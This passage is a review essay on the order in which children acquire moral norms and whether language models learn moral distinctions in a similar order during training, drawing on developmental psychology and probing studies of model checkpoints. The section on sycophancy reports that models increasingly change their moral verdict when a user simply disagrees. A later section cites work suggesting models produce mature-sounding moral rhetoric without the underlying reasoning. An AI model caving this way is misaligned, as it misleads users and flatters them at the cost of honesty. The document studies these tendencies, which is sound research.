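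Learning to lie also seems to improve children's theory of mind and self-control. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes an experiment with children of about 40 months who had shown no ability to lie. Over four days, researchers taught half of them to win treats by deceiving an adult, and those children then outperformed the rest on tests of both skills. Most children may learn to deceive without being taught. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes a ten-day version of such a game in which most children worked out how to deceive within the first few sessions and then kept doing it.

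Ding and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of dependence, but the lessons made it easier for the children to deceive people. It would be a mistake to call their earlier truthfulness honesty, because they couldn't yet deceive anyone or hadn't seen the point of it.

### What children count as a lie, and which lies they condemn

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), asked children to compare lies. In one story, a child claims to have seen a dog as big as a cow. In another, a child falsely tells a parent that the teacher gave good marks. Younger children tended to think the first lie was naughtier, because no dog is that big. Older children tended to condemn the second, which a parent might believe. Piaget concluded that young children judge a lie by how far it is from the truth and pay little attention to the intention to deceive. The finding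 fit his wider theory that children begin by treating morality as obedience to authority and come to judge for themselves by the age of eight to ten, as Killen and Smetana summarise it in *Origins and Development of Morality*.

Later researchers found that Piaget had underestimated young children. Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner (1984) told children stories in which a speaker had been misled and passed on something false in good faith. Most of the young children called this a lie. But they took the speaker's good intention into account when deciding how much the speaker deserved a reward. They used the word "lie" too broadly, but their moral judgement already distinguished a lie from a mistake.

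Children also learn that some lies are acceptable. In *Emergence of White-Lie Telling in Children* (Talwar and Lee, 2002), an experimenter with a conspicuous mark on her nose asked children aged three to seven, "Do I look okay for the photo?" Most said yes. Lewis puts the figure at 89% of 98 children, with no difference by age. Ahern and colleagues object that the question never mentions the mark, so a three-year-old could say yes without contradicting what was in plain view.

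Judgements of polite lies are easier to interpret. Lewis describes a study by Gail Heyman and colleagues in which children aged seven to twelve heard about characters who lied about liking a present and others who lied about damaging a library book. The children were fairly neutral about the lies about the present but condemned those about the book. Parents often teach children the difference, for instance by telling them to say they like Grandma's present.

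Which lies children excuse also depends on where they grow up. Kang Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, asked children aged seven, nine and eleven about a child who does a good deed and then denies it. Canadian children disapproved of the denial because it was a lie. The older the Chinese children were, the more they approved of the denial and the less they approved of admitting the good deed, which fits the value their schools and families place on modesty. Both groups condemned lying to cover up bad behaviour. Disapproval of such lies is probably the best candidate for a norm of honesty that children in different places acquire, but a comparison of two countries can't show that it is universal.

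### Condemning lies and telling them

Talwar and colleagues had the same children play the peeking game and answer questions about lies, so they could compare what the children thought of lying with what they did. The questions were about a girl called Katy, who eats a sweet against her teacher's orders and then denies it. The children also imagined that they had broken a glass their mother had told them not to touch, and said what they would tell her.

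| Age | Called Katy's denial a lie | Said Katy should tell the truth | Said they would admit breaking the glass | Peekers who admitted peeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 73% | 32% | 63% |
| 4 | 86% | 77% | 61% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% | 88% | 20% |
| 6 | 96% | 92% | 83% | 5% |
| 7 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 16% |

In the last two columns, the share of children who said they would own up rises with age, while the share who did so falls. Three-year-olds owned up more often than they said they would. All the seven-year-olds said they would own up, but only three of the 19 who peeked did. Older children also rated Katy's lie as worse than younger ones did.

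Within an age group, children who gave better answers about lying were no more likely to confess. In a second experiment with 103 children, those who lied were more likely than those who confessed to have recognised Katy's denial as a lie. Almost all the older children gave the approved answers, which makes a connection hard to detect. Talwar and colleagues therefore looked separately at the three-year-olds, whose answers varied more, and again found no connection. However, they had at most 23 three-year-olds in any analysis, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

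Children's attitudes to lying seem to influence how much they lie later. Dykstra, Willoughby and Evans (2024), in *Longitudinal Associations between Lie Evaluations and Frequency*, followed 1,128 children and adolescents with an average age of eleven and a half. They asked participants what they thought of lying to parents to gain some independence, and how often they lied to parents and friends. Among the children, evaluations of such lies predicted how much they lied later. Among the adolescents, evaluations predicted later lying to parents, and how often they lied also predicted their later evaluations. Teenagers may adjust their standards to fit their habits. The study was observational, so a third factor, such as a deteriorating relationship with parents, could explain both the attitudes and the lying.

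### Promises, stories and permission

Talwar and colleagues also looked for ways to make children more truthful, because courts in North America often question child witnesses about lying and have them promise to tell the truth. In their third experiment, children who had finished the peeking game either discussed lying with the experimenter or promised to tell the truth. Of those who had peeked, 75% lied after the discussion and 59% after the promise. The discussion seemed to have almost no effect, since about 80% had lied in the first experiment, when they were questioned without any preparation. The promise made hardly any difference to three-year-olds, perhaps because they don't yet understand what a promise commits them to.

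Some stories also make children more honest. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Kang Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) read a story to children aged three to seven before asking whether they had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, did not make children more truthful than a story unrelated to honesty. Children were more truthful after hearing the tale of George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting that he cut down a cherry tree. When the researchers rewrote the tale to focus on the bad consequences of lying, the benefit disappeared. Hearing that honesty earns approval apparently promoted honesty more than hearing that lies bring punishment, though the researchers tested the children only minutes after the story.

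PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* reports experiments in which children who were told they were allowed to lie in a game lied less than children who had heard nothing about lying. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the test with a plan fixed in advance. They took this as a sign that moral concern persists even when an adult suspends the rule. The word "lie" may also have made children see a winning move in the game as something they had learned to disapprove of.

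## Whether children acquire these norms in a fixed order, and why

The best-known accounts of a fixed order in moral development are about ways of reasoning rather than particular norms. Piaget, and later Kohlberg, held that children pass through stages in an invariant sequence, meaning that nobody skips a stage and people rarely fall back. Each stage is a whole way of reasoning that a child applies to moral questions of every kind. A child who condemns hitting one year and lying the next has changed stage only if the child's way of deciding what is wrong has also changed.

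### Stages of moral reasoning

Piaget told children about a boy who broke 15 cups by accident and another, Henry, who broke one cup while climbing to take jam. According to Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, children under six typically said the first boy was naughtier, while older children picked Henry. Piaget concluded, partly from answers like these, that moral reasoning has two stages with a transition between them.

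Kohlberg gave older children and adults harder problems. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored people's reasons and ignored whether they thought Heinz should steal. At the first of his six stages, people explain right and wrong by punishment, and at the second by what each side gets out of a deal. At the third they appeal to the approval of people close to them, and at the fourth to law and social order. At the last two they appeal to rights and principles that they can use to criticise the law.

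Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, puts Kohlberg's core sample at 72 boys. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) later reported the results of interviewing the same people repeatedly as they grew up, which Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* charts. Reasoning at the first two stages declined sharply in early adolescence. Stage three reasoning rose and then fell, stage four rose steadily into young adulthood, and stage five remained rare. Interviewing the same people repeatedly is much better than comparing ten-year-olds with twenty-year-olds, because it shows whether each person went through the stages in the same order.

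The participants in that study were all male and came from relatively well-off families. Evidence from elsewhere mostly agrees with its findings. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, judged that the available data met the criteria for a strict stage model across cultures. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* reports that reviews found the same order at different speeds, though some researchers doubt that the highest level suits cultures that put the community before individual principle.

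*Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, by Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, found no clear evidence that the stages came in a specific order. The study followed an earlier team's procedure with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative group of adults. It used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate ready-made reasons instead of producing their own. Rating reasons is easier than thinking of them, so this finding counts only modestly against the interview results.

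There is fairly good evidence that people's explanations of moral choices change in a regular order, at least up to the fourth stage. This is little help to someone planning to teach norms about harm, then fairness, then honesty. Colby and colleagues' data start at age ten, when children have condemned both hitting and lying for years. Each stage also covers all the norms. A person at the first stage and a person at the fourth may both condemn lying, one because liars get punished and the other because society depends on trust. A developer who copied Kohlberg's sequence would teach all the norms together and make the *reasons* for them more sophisticated over time, which resembles Aydin and colleagues' plan for teaching honesty.

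### Moral rules and conventions

Kohlberg believed children between about two and a half and six understand "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished". If so, they should think of the rule against hitting much as they think of a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted this, and in the 1970s he began the research that psychologists call social domain theory. He proposed that children develop separate bodies of knowledge about morality, which concerns harm, justice and rights, and about convention, which helps groups coordinate.

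The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's test, in which an interviewer asks a child whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, if an adult allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country, and why. By Turiel's criteria, a child who says it would still be wrong in every case has made a moral judgement, while one who says it would be fine under those conditions has treated it as a breach of convention.

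In many such studies over the following decade, children typically gave the moral pattern for unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying property, and mentioned the harm. They gave the conventional pattern for chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name, and mentioned rules, order or punishment. Most children distinguished the two by their fourth birthday. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe the two kinds of knowledge as emerging at the same time rather than in stages.

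Children's bodies also respond differently to the two kinds of misdeed. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 students a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game wrongly. In every age group, participants' pupils reacted differently to the two videos.

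A meta-analysis of 95 effect sizes from 18 studies, covering 2,707 children with an average age of 7.3, found a moderate difference between moral and conventional judgements. The difference was larger for Turiel's defining questions, such as whether an authority could permit the act, than for questions about how unacceptable the act was or how much punishment it deserved. The difference also grew with age, so three- and four-year-olds can distinguish the two kinds of norm but are still learning to do so. Children may learn conventions more slowly than moral rules. In *Social knowledge and social reasoning abilities in a neurotypical population*, four-year-olds had more trouble recognising inappropriate behaviour when it broke a convention than when it broke a moral rule, and children mastered both by about seven.

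Piaget and Kohlberg may have been closer to the truth about toddlers. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* describes a study of 93 children in Munich, tested at two and a half and again at three and a half. The children watched puppets hurt someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. Their judgements of the moral and conventional misdeeds correlated at .78 at the younger age and at .30 a year later. The two-year-olds may not yet have distinguished the two kinds of rule, or some may have disapproved of everything they were asked about.

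In the same study, children who condemned the sorting mistakes more strongly at two and a half tended to condemn the moral misdeeds more strongly a year later, with a coefficient of 0.48. This may not show that the later judgement depends on the earlier one. The two judgements were so closely related at the first test that it would be hard to separate their effects statistically, and a general readiness to disapprove could also explain the link. If the result did show dependence, it would mean that learning the rules of a game helps children learn not to hurt people, which is the reverse of the order that supporters of a harm-first curriculum propose.

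### The distinction in four countries

Yazdi (2022), in *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, tested how well the distinction between moral and conventional norms holds across cultures. She and her colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2026. In the first experiment, 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and South Korea used a six-point scale to rate moral misdeeds, such as hitting someone and tearing up another child's drawing, and conventional ones, such as wearing a bathing suit to school and putting shoes on the lunch table.

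Canadian children rated the conventional misdeeds about half a point more acceptable than the moral ones. In India, the difference appeared only as children got older. Korean children showed no reliable difference overall, partly because they rated calling a teacher by her first name almost as badly as the scale allowed. Iranian children rated the two kinds almost identically.

Yazdi suspected that the list of misdeeds was the problem. Wearing a bathing suit to school can have legal consequences in Iran, so it is a poor example of a mere convention there. She tested another 63 Iranian children, aged 5 to 14, adding local examples such as turning one's back on an elder or wearing house slippers to a party. These children rated the local breaches of convention more acceptable than the moral misdeeds, and more permissible if there were no rule against them, if everyone did them or if they happened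 in a faraway country.

The second group was older, averaging 10.1 years compared with 7.7 for the Iranian children in the first experiment. But age alone cannot explain the new result, because these children still rated the original conventional misdeeds as harshly as the moral ones. They also rated religious offences, such as telling a joke during prayer, as harshly as moral ones, but accepted that these offences might be fine in a faraway country. This shows that a child can think an act very bad without thinking it wrong everywhere. Yazdi did not repeat the test with local examples in India or Korea, so it is less certain why the distinction was weaker there.

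Turiel's theory counts heavily against the idea that children start with obedience and later discover morality. But it does not set out an order in which children acquire norms about harm, fairness and honesty. Harm and fairness both belong to Turiel's moral domain, and lying can too when it hurts or cheats someone.

### Moral words in children's speech

Comparing when children acquire different norms requires a measure that works for all of them. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, used the words children say. They analysed about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and 626,000 by their caretakers. The utterances came from 44 collections of transcripts, according to Medical Xpress' *The emergence of moral foundations in children's speech* (2024).

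Ramezani and colleagues searched for about 2,000 words from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns about care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity. Many of these words also have non-moral meanings, as *fair* does in "science fair", so the researchers grouped sentences by meaning, had people judge whether 1,371 of them had moral content, and used those judgements to classify the rest.

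Words about care and harm made up more than 95% of one-year-olds' moral talk. Words about fairness and cheating grew gradually to more than 10% by age six. Words about authority reached about 5% by age five, and words about loyalty never passed 2%. Girls and boys showed the same pattern, and *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the results also held across social class and race. Differences in how easy the words are to learn do not fully explain the order. For example, children typically learn words about fairness and loyalty at similar ages, yet they talked about fairness earlier.

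This is the best evidence that concerns about harm come before concerns about fairness, but it depends on debatable choices about what counts as moral talk. One example of care is "help Carrie wash dish", and a toddler who says "help" may not be thinking about morality. The word "dirty" was also common from an early age, and purity words as a whole were more frequent than fairness words. Ramezani and colleagues still put purity last in their sequence, because children nearly always meant physical dirt. If the researchers had been equally strict about "help", talk of care might not have appeared so early.

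The dictionary has no separate category for honesty. Ramezani and colleagues give "are you being honest with me" as an example of loyalty, while "lying" seems to fall under cheating, so the study can't show whether honesty comes after fairness.

### How the order changes with the measure

Before counting words, Ramezani and colleagues assembled a timeline from earlier experiments, which put care at five or six months and fairness at about nine months. They warned that the timeline was only approximate, because psychologists had tested care by where babies look and reach, and authority by what much older children say. The early age for care also came from experiments in which babies saw one character help and another hinder, and a large replication by Lucca and colleagues has since weakened the evidence for that age.

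| Measure | Harm | Fairness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where babies look or reach | Lucca and colleagues found no preference for helpers at 5 to 10 months; Woo and colleagues found one at 11 months | Surian and colleagues cite signs from 4 months; Schmidt and Sommerville found them at 15 months | No established infant test |
| Which moral words children use | Common from age 1 | Rare at 1, over a tenth of moral talk by 6 | Not counted separately |
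| What children say is right | Hitting is wrong, by age 3 | Sharing about half is right, by ages 3 to 4 | Owning up is right, according to 73% of three-year-olds |
| What children do at a cost to themselves | Help a hungry child, at 5 | Refuse the larger share at about 5 in Finland and 8 in Boston, and at no age tested in four of seven societies | Of those who had peeked at a toy, 63% admitted it at 3 and 16% at 7 |

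Fairness could come first if we judge by babies' looking behaviour, but if we judge by what children say is right, they acquire all three norms at about age three. Honesty could be the first or the last norm to affect behaviour, depending on whether a three-year-old's confession counts as honesty.

The behaviour in the last row, which requires a sacrifice, comes closest to the proposed order of harm, fairness and honesty, but the sacrifices are hard to compare. The result for harm comes from an experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, in which German five-year-olds gave a cereal bar to an absent child who was hungry, even though other children had acted selfishly. Giving up four sweets may be harder than giving away a cereal bar, and admitting a misdeed may be harder than either. The experiment also measured helping, which is different from refraining from hurting someone. Competing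 obligations affect behaviour too, and *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* reports that children as young as five sometimes put returning a favour ahead of honesty.

*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) measured fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in a single project. The researchers tested 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador, who live by hunting and gardening. They also asked other children and adults in each place what people ought to do. According to Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation*, younger children in all five societies tended to act in their own interest, and older ones behaved more like the adults around them.

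Those adults did not all want the same thing. Shuar children focused on getting the most out of the available sweets and wasting none, which Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes as the local norm. Children often knew what honesty required before they consistently did it. Children and adults in every society studied agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. The children's starting points were therefore more alike than the norms they eventually followed. An AI developer who wanted to copy how children develop fairness would have to choose a society as well as an age.

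### Four explanations

Where children show a regular order, at least four things could produce it: brain maturation, what adults talk about and correct, the difficulty of the tests, and the dependence of one norm on another. More than one of these can contribute in the same child.

If maturation determines when children acquire a norm, children in very different societies should acquire it at similar ages, and extra teaching should do little to speed them up. ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) reports some evidence that the ages are similar. Bailey House, Joan Silk and their team studied children and adults in eight societies, from cities in Germany and India to rural communities in Ecuador and Vanuatu. The cooperative norms differed, but children began to adopt them within the same age range. Tomasello (2018), in *The normative turn in early moral development*, likewise argues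 that capacities for acting together mature at about three and make new kinds of cooperation possible, which then guide moral development. But in Tomasello's account, fair treatment of partners, enforcement of norms and guilt appear at almost the same time. Such maturation could explain why children become ready to learn norms at about three, but not why they would learn about harm before fairness.

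When children acquire a norm at the same age, that is also weak evidence that maturation is the cause. Piaget and Kohlberg rejected the idea that moral reasoning follows a physical timetable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, they thought that children everywhere have similar motives and live among broadly similar institutions, so trial and error leads them to similar conclusions. In any case, a neural network has no childhood brain growth to wait for. It gains abilities during training, but a developer can test for those directly instead of guessing from the ages of children.

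Another possible explanation is that adults' words and corrections set the order. If so, children should first learn the norms that adults around them emphasise, and the order should change when the emphasis does. Ramezani and colleagues found that caretakers' moral talk followed a similar order to children's, which may mean that children learn from what they hear, or that adults respond to what children bring up. Children were not simply repeating adults, who talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating and often complained that something was "not fair". Under Turiel's theory, children could also learn norms against harm early without much adult instruction, because they can see the victim of a punch cry.

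Some studies look more directly at what adults do. *Caregivers' Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development* draws on caregivers' reports from daily life and finds that the way they reasoned about children's misdeeds predicted how the children developed. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which parents praised and encouraged infants for helping. The infants then helped more in the next task, but only if they were near the start of their second year. Adults' reactions can therefore affect behaviour, although helping more in one task does not show that a child has acquired a norm.

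Ramezani and colleagues also trained simple statistical classifiers on the transcripts. The classifiers were best at recognising care, fairness and physical dirtiness, and tended to mistake authority, loyalty and purity for care or fairness. Since the classifiers have no maturing brain, the mix of topics in the text may be enough to produce some of the pattern seen in children. This gives someone training a language model a reason to check how much text about each norm the training data contains, but not to present the norms one after another, because children hear about all of them from the start.

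An apparent order can also come from the tests alone. Paulus, Eilts and Essler measured four signs of a moral attitude in 94 children at two and a half and three and a half: bodily arousal, protest, judgements of the act and judgements about punishment. The signs were only weakly related at the younger age and more closely related a year later. A two-year-old may therefore seem to have a norm on one test and lack it on another. Researchers could separate this explanation from the others by testing the same children on harm, fairness and honesty, with matching questions and with the child giving up the same amount to follow each norm. If the order disappeared, it would have come from the tests, and AI developers would have no order to copy.

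An AI developer would have a reason to teach one norm before another only if learning the second depended on grasping the first. If children's grasp of fairness depends on their grasp of harm, teaching them about harm should speed up their learning about fairness, and children who have a firm norm of fairness but no norm against harm should be very rare.

The closest evidence concerns moral judgement and theory of mind. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 American children three times over a year, beginning at ages from about two and a half to four. Children who said that hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling would be wrong even if the teacher didn't see had better theory of mind six months later. Theory of mind also seemed to influence later moral judgements, but not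 always by making them stricter. Children with better theory of mind went on to see moral rules as easier to change and offenders as deserving less punishment.

*Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood* reports a related result from 128 children. Those with a more advanced theory of mind gave more weight to people's psychological needs when reasoning about dilemmas at five and a half. The researchers measured moral reasoning only at that age, so they could not test whether it influences theory of mind in turn. Both studies were observational, and families who talk a lot about feelings may help children with both skills.

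Ding and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly choosing which children to teach about other minds. Researchers could likewise randomly assign children to learn about harm or something unrelated, then test which group came to value fairness or honesty sooner. The best-supported links in children are between understanding minds and lying, between understanding minds and judging harm, and between two kinds of judgement about harm. None of these shows that learning about harm helps a child learn about fairness, or that learning about fairness helps with honesty. A developer who relied on these links would have some reason to teach beliefs and intentions before lying, and to teach harm alongside other minds, since understanding minds and judging harm seem to influence each other.

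## The order in which language models pick up moral distinctions

If language models trained on shuffled text pick up moral distinctions in a similar order to children, research on children might help developers predict what a model will learn next. Researchers can check the order by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers save and publish at regular points during training.

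### How probing works

A model early in pretraining can't answer questions sensibly, so researchers examine its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from those numbers which of two kinds of sentence the model has just read. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) used probes to study five aspects of trustworthiness in checkpoints saved during pretraining.

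Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used it to study moral content in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The 37 checkpoints ran from the untrained network to step 36,000, at intervals of 1,000 steps. By the last one, the model had read about 76 billion tokens, or 3% of what the finished model read. The procedure had five steps:

1. Write pairs of similar sentences, one morally loaded and one neutral, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". There were 240 pairs.
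2. Run every sentence through a checkpoint without training it further, and record the activations at each of its 16 layers.
3. For each layer, train a probe on most of the pairs to separate the loaded sentences from the neutral ones.
4. Test the probe on the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.
5. Repeat for every checkpoint, and note when average accuracy across the layers first reaches 70%.

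### Single words before context

A probe can pass this test by detecting words like "betrayed", so Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs, in which the moral difference depends on how mild words combine with the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Two other tests, of emotional tone and grammar, served as comparisons.

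| What the probe had to distinguish | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy of a classifier given only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral differences that depend on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

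The last column comes from a classifier that counted words and didn't use the language model. The easier a distinction was for that classifier, the earlier it appeared in the model. The sequence may therefore reflect how easily each distinction can be detected from vocabulary, which wouldn't require a specifically moral kind of development. The 5,000-step figure is approximate. It comes from averaging four runs that divided the sentences differently and reached 70% at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000.

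Reblitz-Richardson had better evidence that the model eventually combines words to draw a moral distinction. The harder pairs were of four types, which contrasted in motive, recipient, consequence or role. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth could not rely on familiar words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word counter. As the model trained, accuracy on this test passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off by about step 9,000. The point in training at which the distinction appears depends on the test used, as does the age at which children appear to acquire a norm.

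Probe accuracy on the easy pairs barely changed after step 4,000, so it was little use for studying later learning. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise could be added to the activations before a probe failed. In one experiment, three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint were trained further, one on fables and fairy tales, one on flat statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probes were about equally accurate on all three, but failed with less noise on the model trained on flat statements. The difference was small after correcting for the overall size of the activations, and training on fables did no better than training on Darwin. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against teaching norms as bare rules, but doesn't support teaching them through moral stories.

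### Harm, fairness and four other categories

The 240 easy pairs covered six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which Ramezani and colleagues also used to classify children's moral words. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for each category. The table shows accuracy at whichever layer did best.

| Category | Untrained | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
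| Care | 69% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Fairness | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Liberty | 69% | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Purity | 69% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| Loyalty | 63% | 63% | 94% | 100% |

Authority reached 100% accuracy first, and care and fairness followed together at step 2,000. This order is very different from the proposed one of harm, fairness and honesty, but the result is too uncertain to count against it. Each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, so the gap between authority and care at step 1,000 is a difference of two sentences. Even the untrained network scored well above 50%, because picking the best of 16 layers inflates the score by chance. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the differences between categories are within sampling noise, and that the reliable finding is that all six were easy to detect by step 3,000.

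A real order could still exist within those first steps. The model trains on about two billion tokens between checkpoints, so care could come well before fairness without the study detecting it. Finding out would take more frequent checkpoints, far more test sentences, and a separate set of sentences about honesty, which is not one of the theory's six categories.

### From a shared signal to separate categories

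If a model's grasp of fairness grew out of its grasp of harm, its representations of the two might show some trace of this. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the probes for the six categories at the same 37 checkpoints. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activation space along which morally loaded sentences differ from neutral ones. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

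The average cosine between the probes for different moral categories was 0.06 in the untrained network. It rose to 0.18 at step 1,000 and peaked at 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The categories therefore came to share an element early in training, then became slightly less similar. In the finished model, six non-moral distinctions, including tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013, so the shared element is not common to all probes. It might still reflect emotional charge rather than morality, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson did not test.

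This pattern is easier to explain if the model first picks up a broad signal that a sentence is morally loaded and then refines it. It provides no evidence that care came first and the other categories developed from it. But two directions can be similar because the same words appear in both sets of sentences, so the angles between directions cannot establish whether one category depends on another.

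Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity because they hold groups together. The model's directions showed no sign of this division. The most consistent pairing was care with purity, which are on opposite sides of it. With only six categories, however, no result on the statistical test could have reached the usual threshold for significance.

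### How word frequency can produce an order

A model may learn one distinction before another simply because it sees more examples of it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn to represent factual relationships, such as the one between countries and their largest cities. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a simple and reliable representation tended to form once the paired names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether they reached that count early or late in training. A smaller OLMo model needed about 4,000 appearances.

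If a model learns a pair of terms after seeing it a certain number of times, then in shuffled text it will learn a pair that appears ten times as often in about a tenth of the time. If moral distinctions work similarly, and people write about violence far more than about unfair shares, a model will learn about harm before fairness. That order would not show whether learning about fairness depends on learning about harm first.

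Merullo and colleagues studied facts rather than norms, so extending their result to morality is a conjecture. Researchers could test it on models whose training text is public. They would count how often each kind of moral example had appeared by each checkpoint, then check whether models still learned some distinctions before others when the examples were equally common.

### Encoding a norm and acting on it

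A model encodes a distinction if its activations contain the information needed to make it, but the model acts on a norm only if that information affects what it says or does.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined both encoding and behaviour in seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model (pretrained only) and its post-trained version. They used short scenarios to find directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, then tested those directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Their baseline was breaches of social convention, following Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. In all seven base models, all five directions separated moral content from this baseline better than chance, though sometimes only slightly.

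Post-training then sharpened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama model and blurred all five distinctions in the smallest Qwen model. The distinctions were present before developers began deliberately shaping the assistant's behaviour, so a curriculum that started at post-training would not teach them from scratch.

Yu and colleagues also added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted steadily towards the matching category as they added more of the direction. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the activations themselves. But a questionnaire measures what a model endorses, which can be far from how it acts, as it was for the children who said they should share half their stickers but didn't.

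In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested whether models stick to a moral verdict, using 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. In one example, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" into the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then disagreed without giving a reason, and the model gave a second verdict.

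At the end of the first stage of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to switch its answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark. After 2,000 steps of midtraining on data that included instructions, the gap was 59 points. Reblitz-Richardson had found that probes at many layers of this model were almost perfectly accurate on moral sentences well before the first stage ended, so the model's tendency to switch changed greatly long after the moral distinction had become easy to detect.

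The model also switched 46% of the time after a neutral remark, but it may still have had a consistent verdict on each story. Huang and Cai planted both verdicts for every story, so a model that always gave its own answer would switch about half the time.

The timing varied between models. Apertus, an openly released Swiss model, gave way much less until post-training, while K2-Horizon already did so at its earliest available checkpoint. A developer who relied on probes to decide when a model had learned one norm and was ready for the next could move on long before the first norm reliably affected the model's answers.

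Language models also learn to refuse harmful requests separately from learning to encode moral content. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that OLMo-3 forms its moral distinctions in pretraining but learns to refuse largely in post-training, and that its refusal relies mainly on a signal of harm.

### Scoring models on Kohlberg's stages

Other researchers have graded models' moral explanations on Kohlberg's six stages rather than examining the models' activations. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other language models assign each answer to a stage. Of more than 600 answers, 55% were at stage five and 31% at stage six. Only 10% were at stage four, where the researchers put about half of human answers. Every model's average stage was at least 5.0, including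 that of a model with just 8 billion parameters.

These results can't show whether the models passed through the lower stages, because Kasat and colleagues tested only finished models. They compared models of different sizes, but a small finished model is not equivalent to a large model early in training. Repeating the test on checkpoints saved during training would be more informative, though the earliest checkpoints could not write answers that could be graded.

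Kasat and colleagues suspect that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. Part of their evidence is that some models gave reasons at Kohlberg's stage five or six for choices that seemed to belong to stage three or four. The comparison is questionable because Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons, not choices.

The high scores may also be partly circular, because post-training rewards talk of rights and universal principles, which also earns a high stage. Kasat and colleagues point to a model tuned for coding as a partial check, which they say had less of this training and scored lower. But its average of 5.33 was higher than that of several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. The graders were also post-trained language models, and the researchers did not check their grades against human ones.

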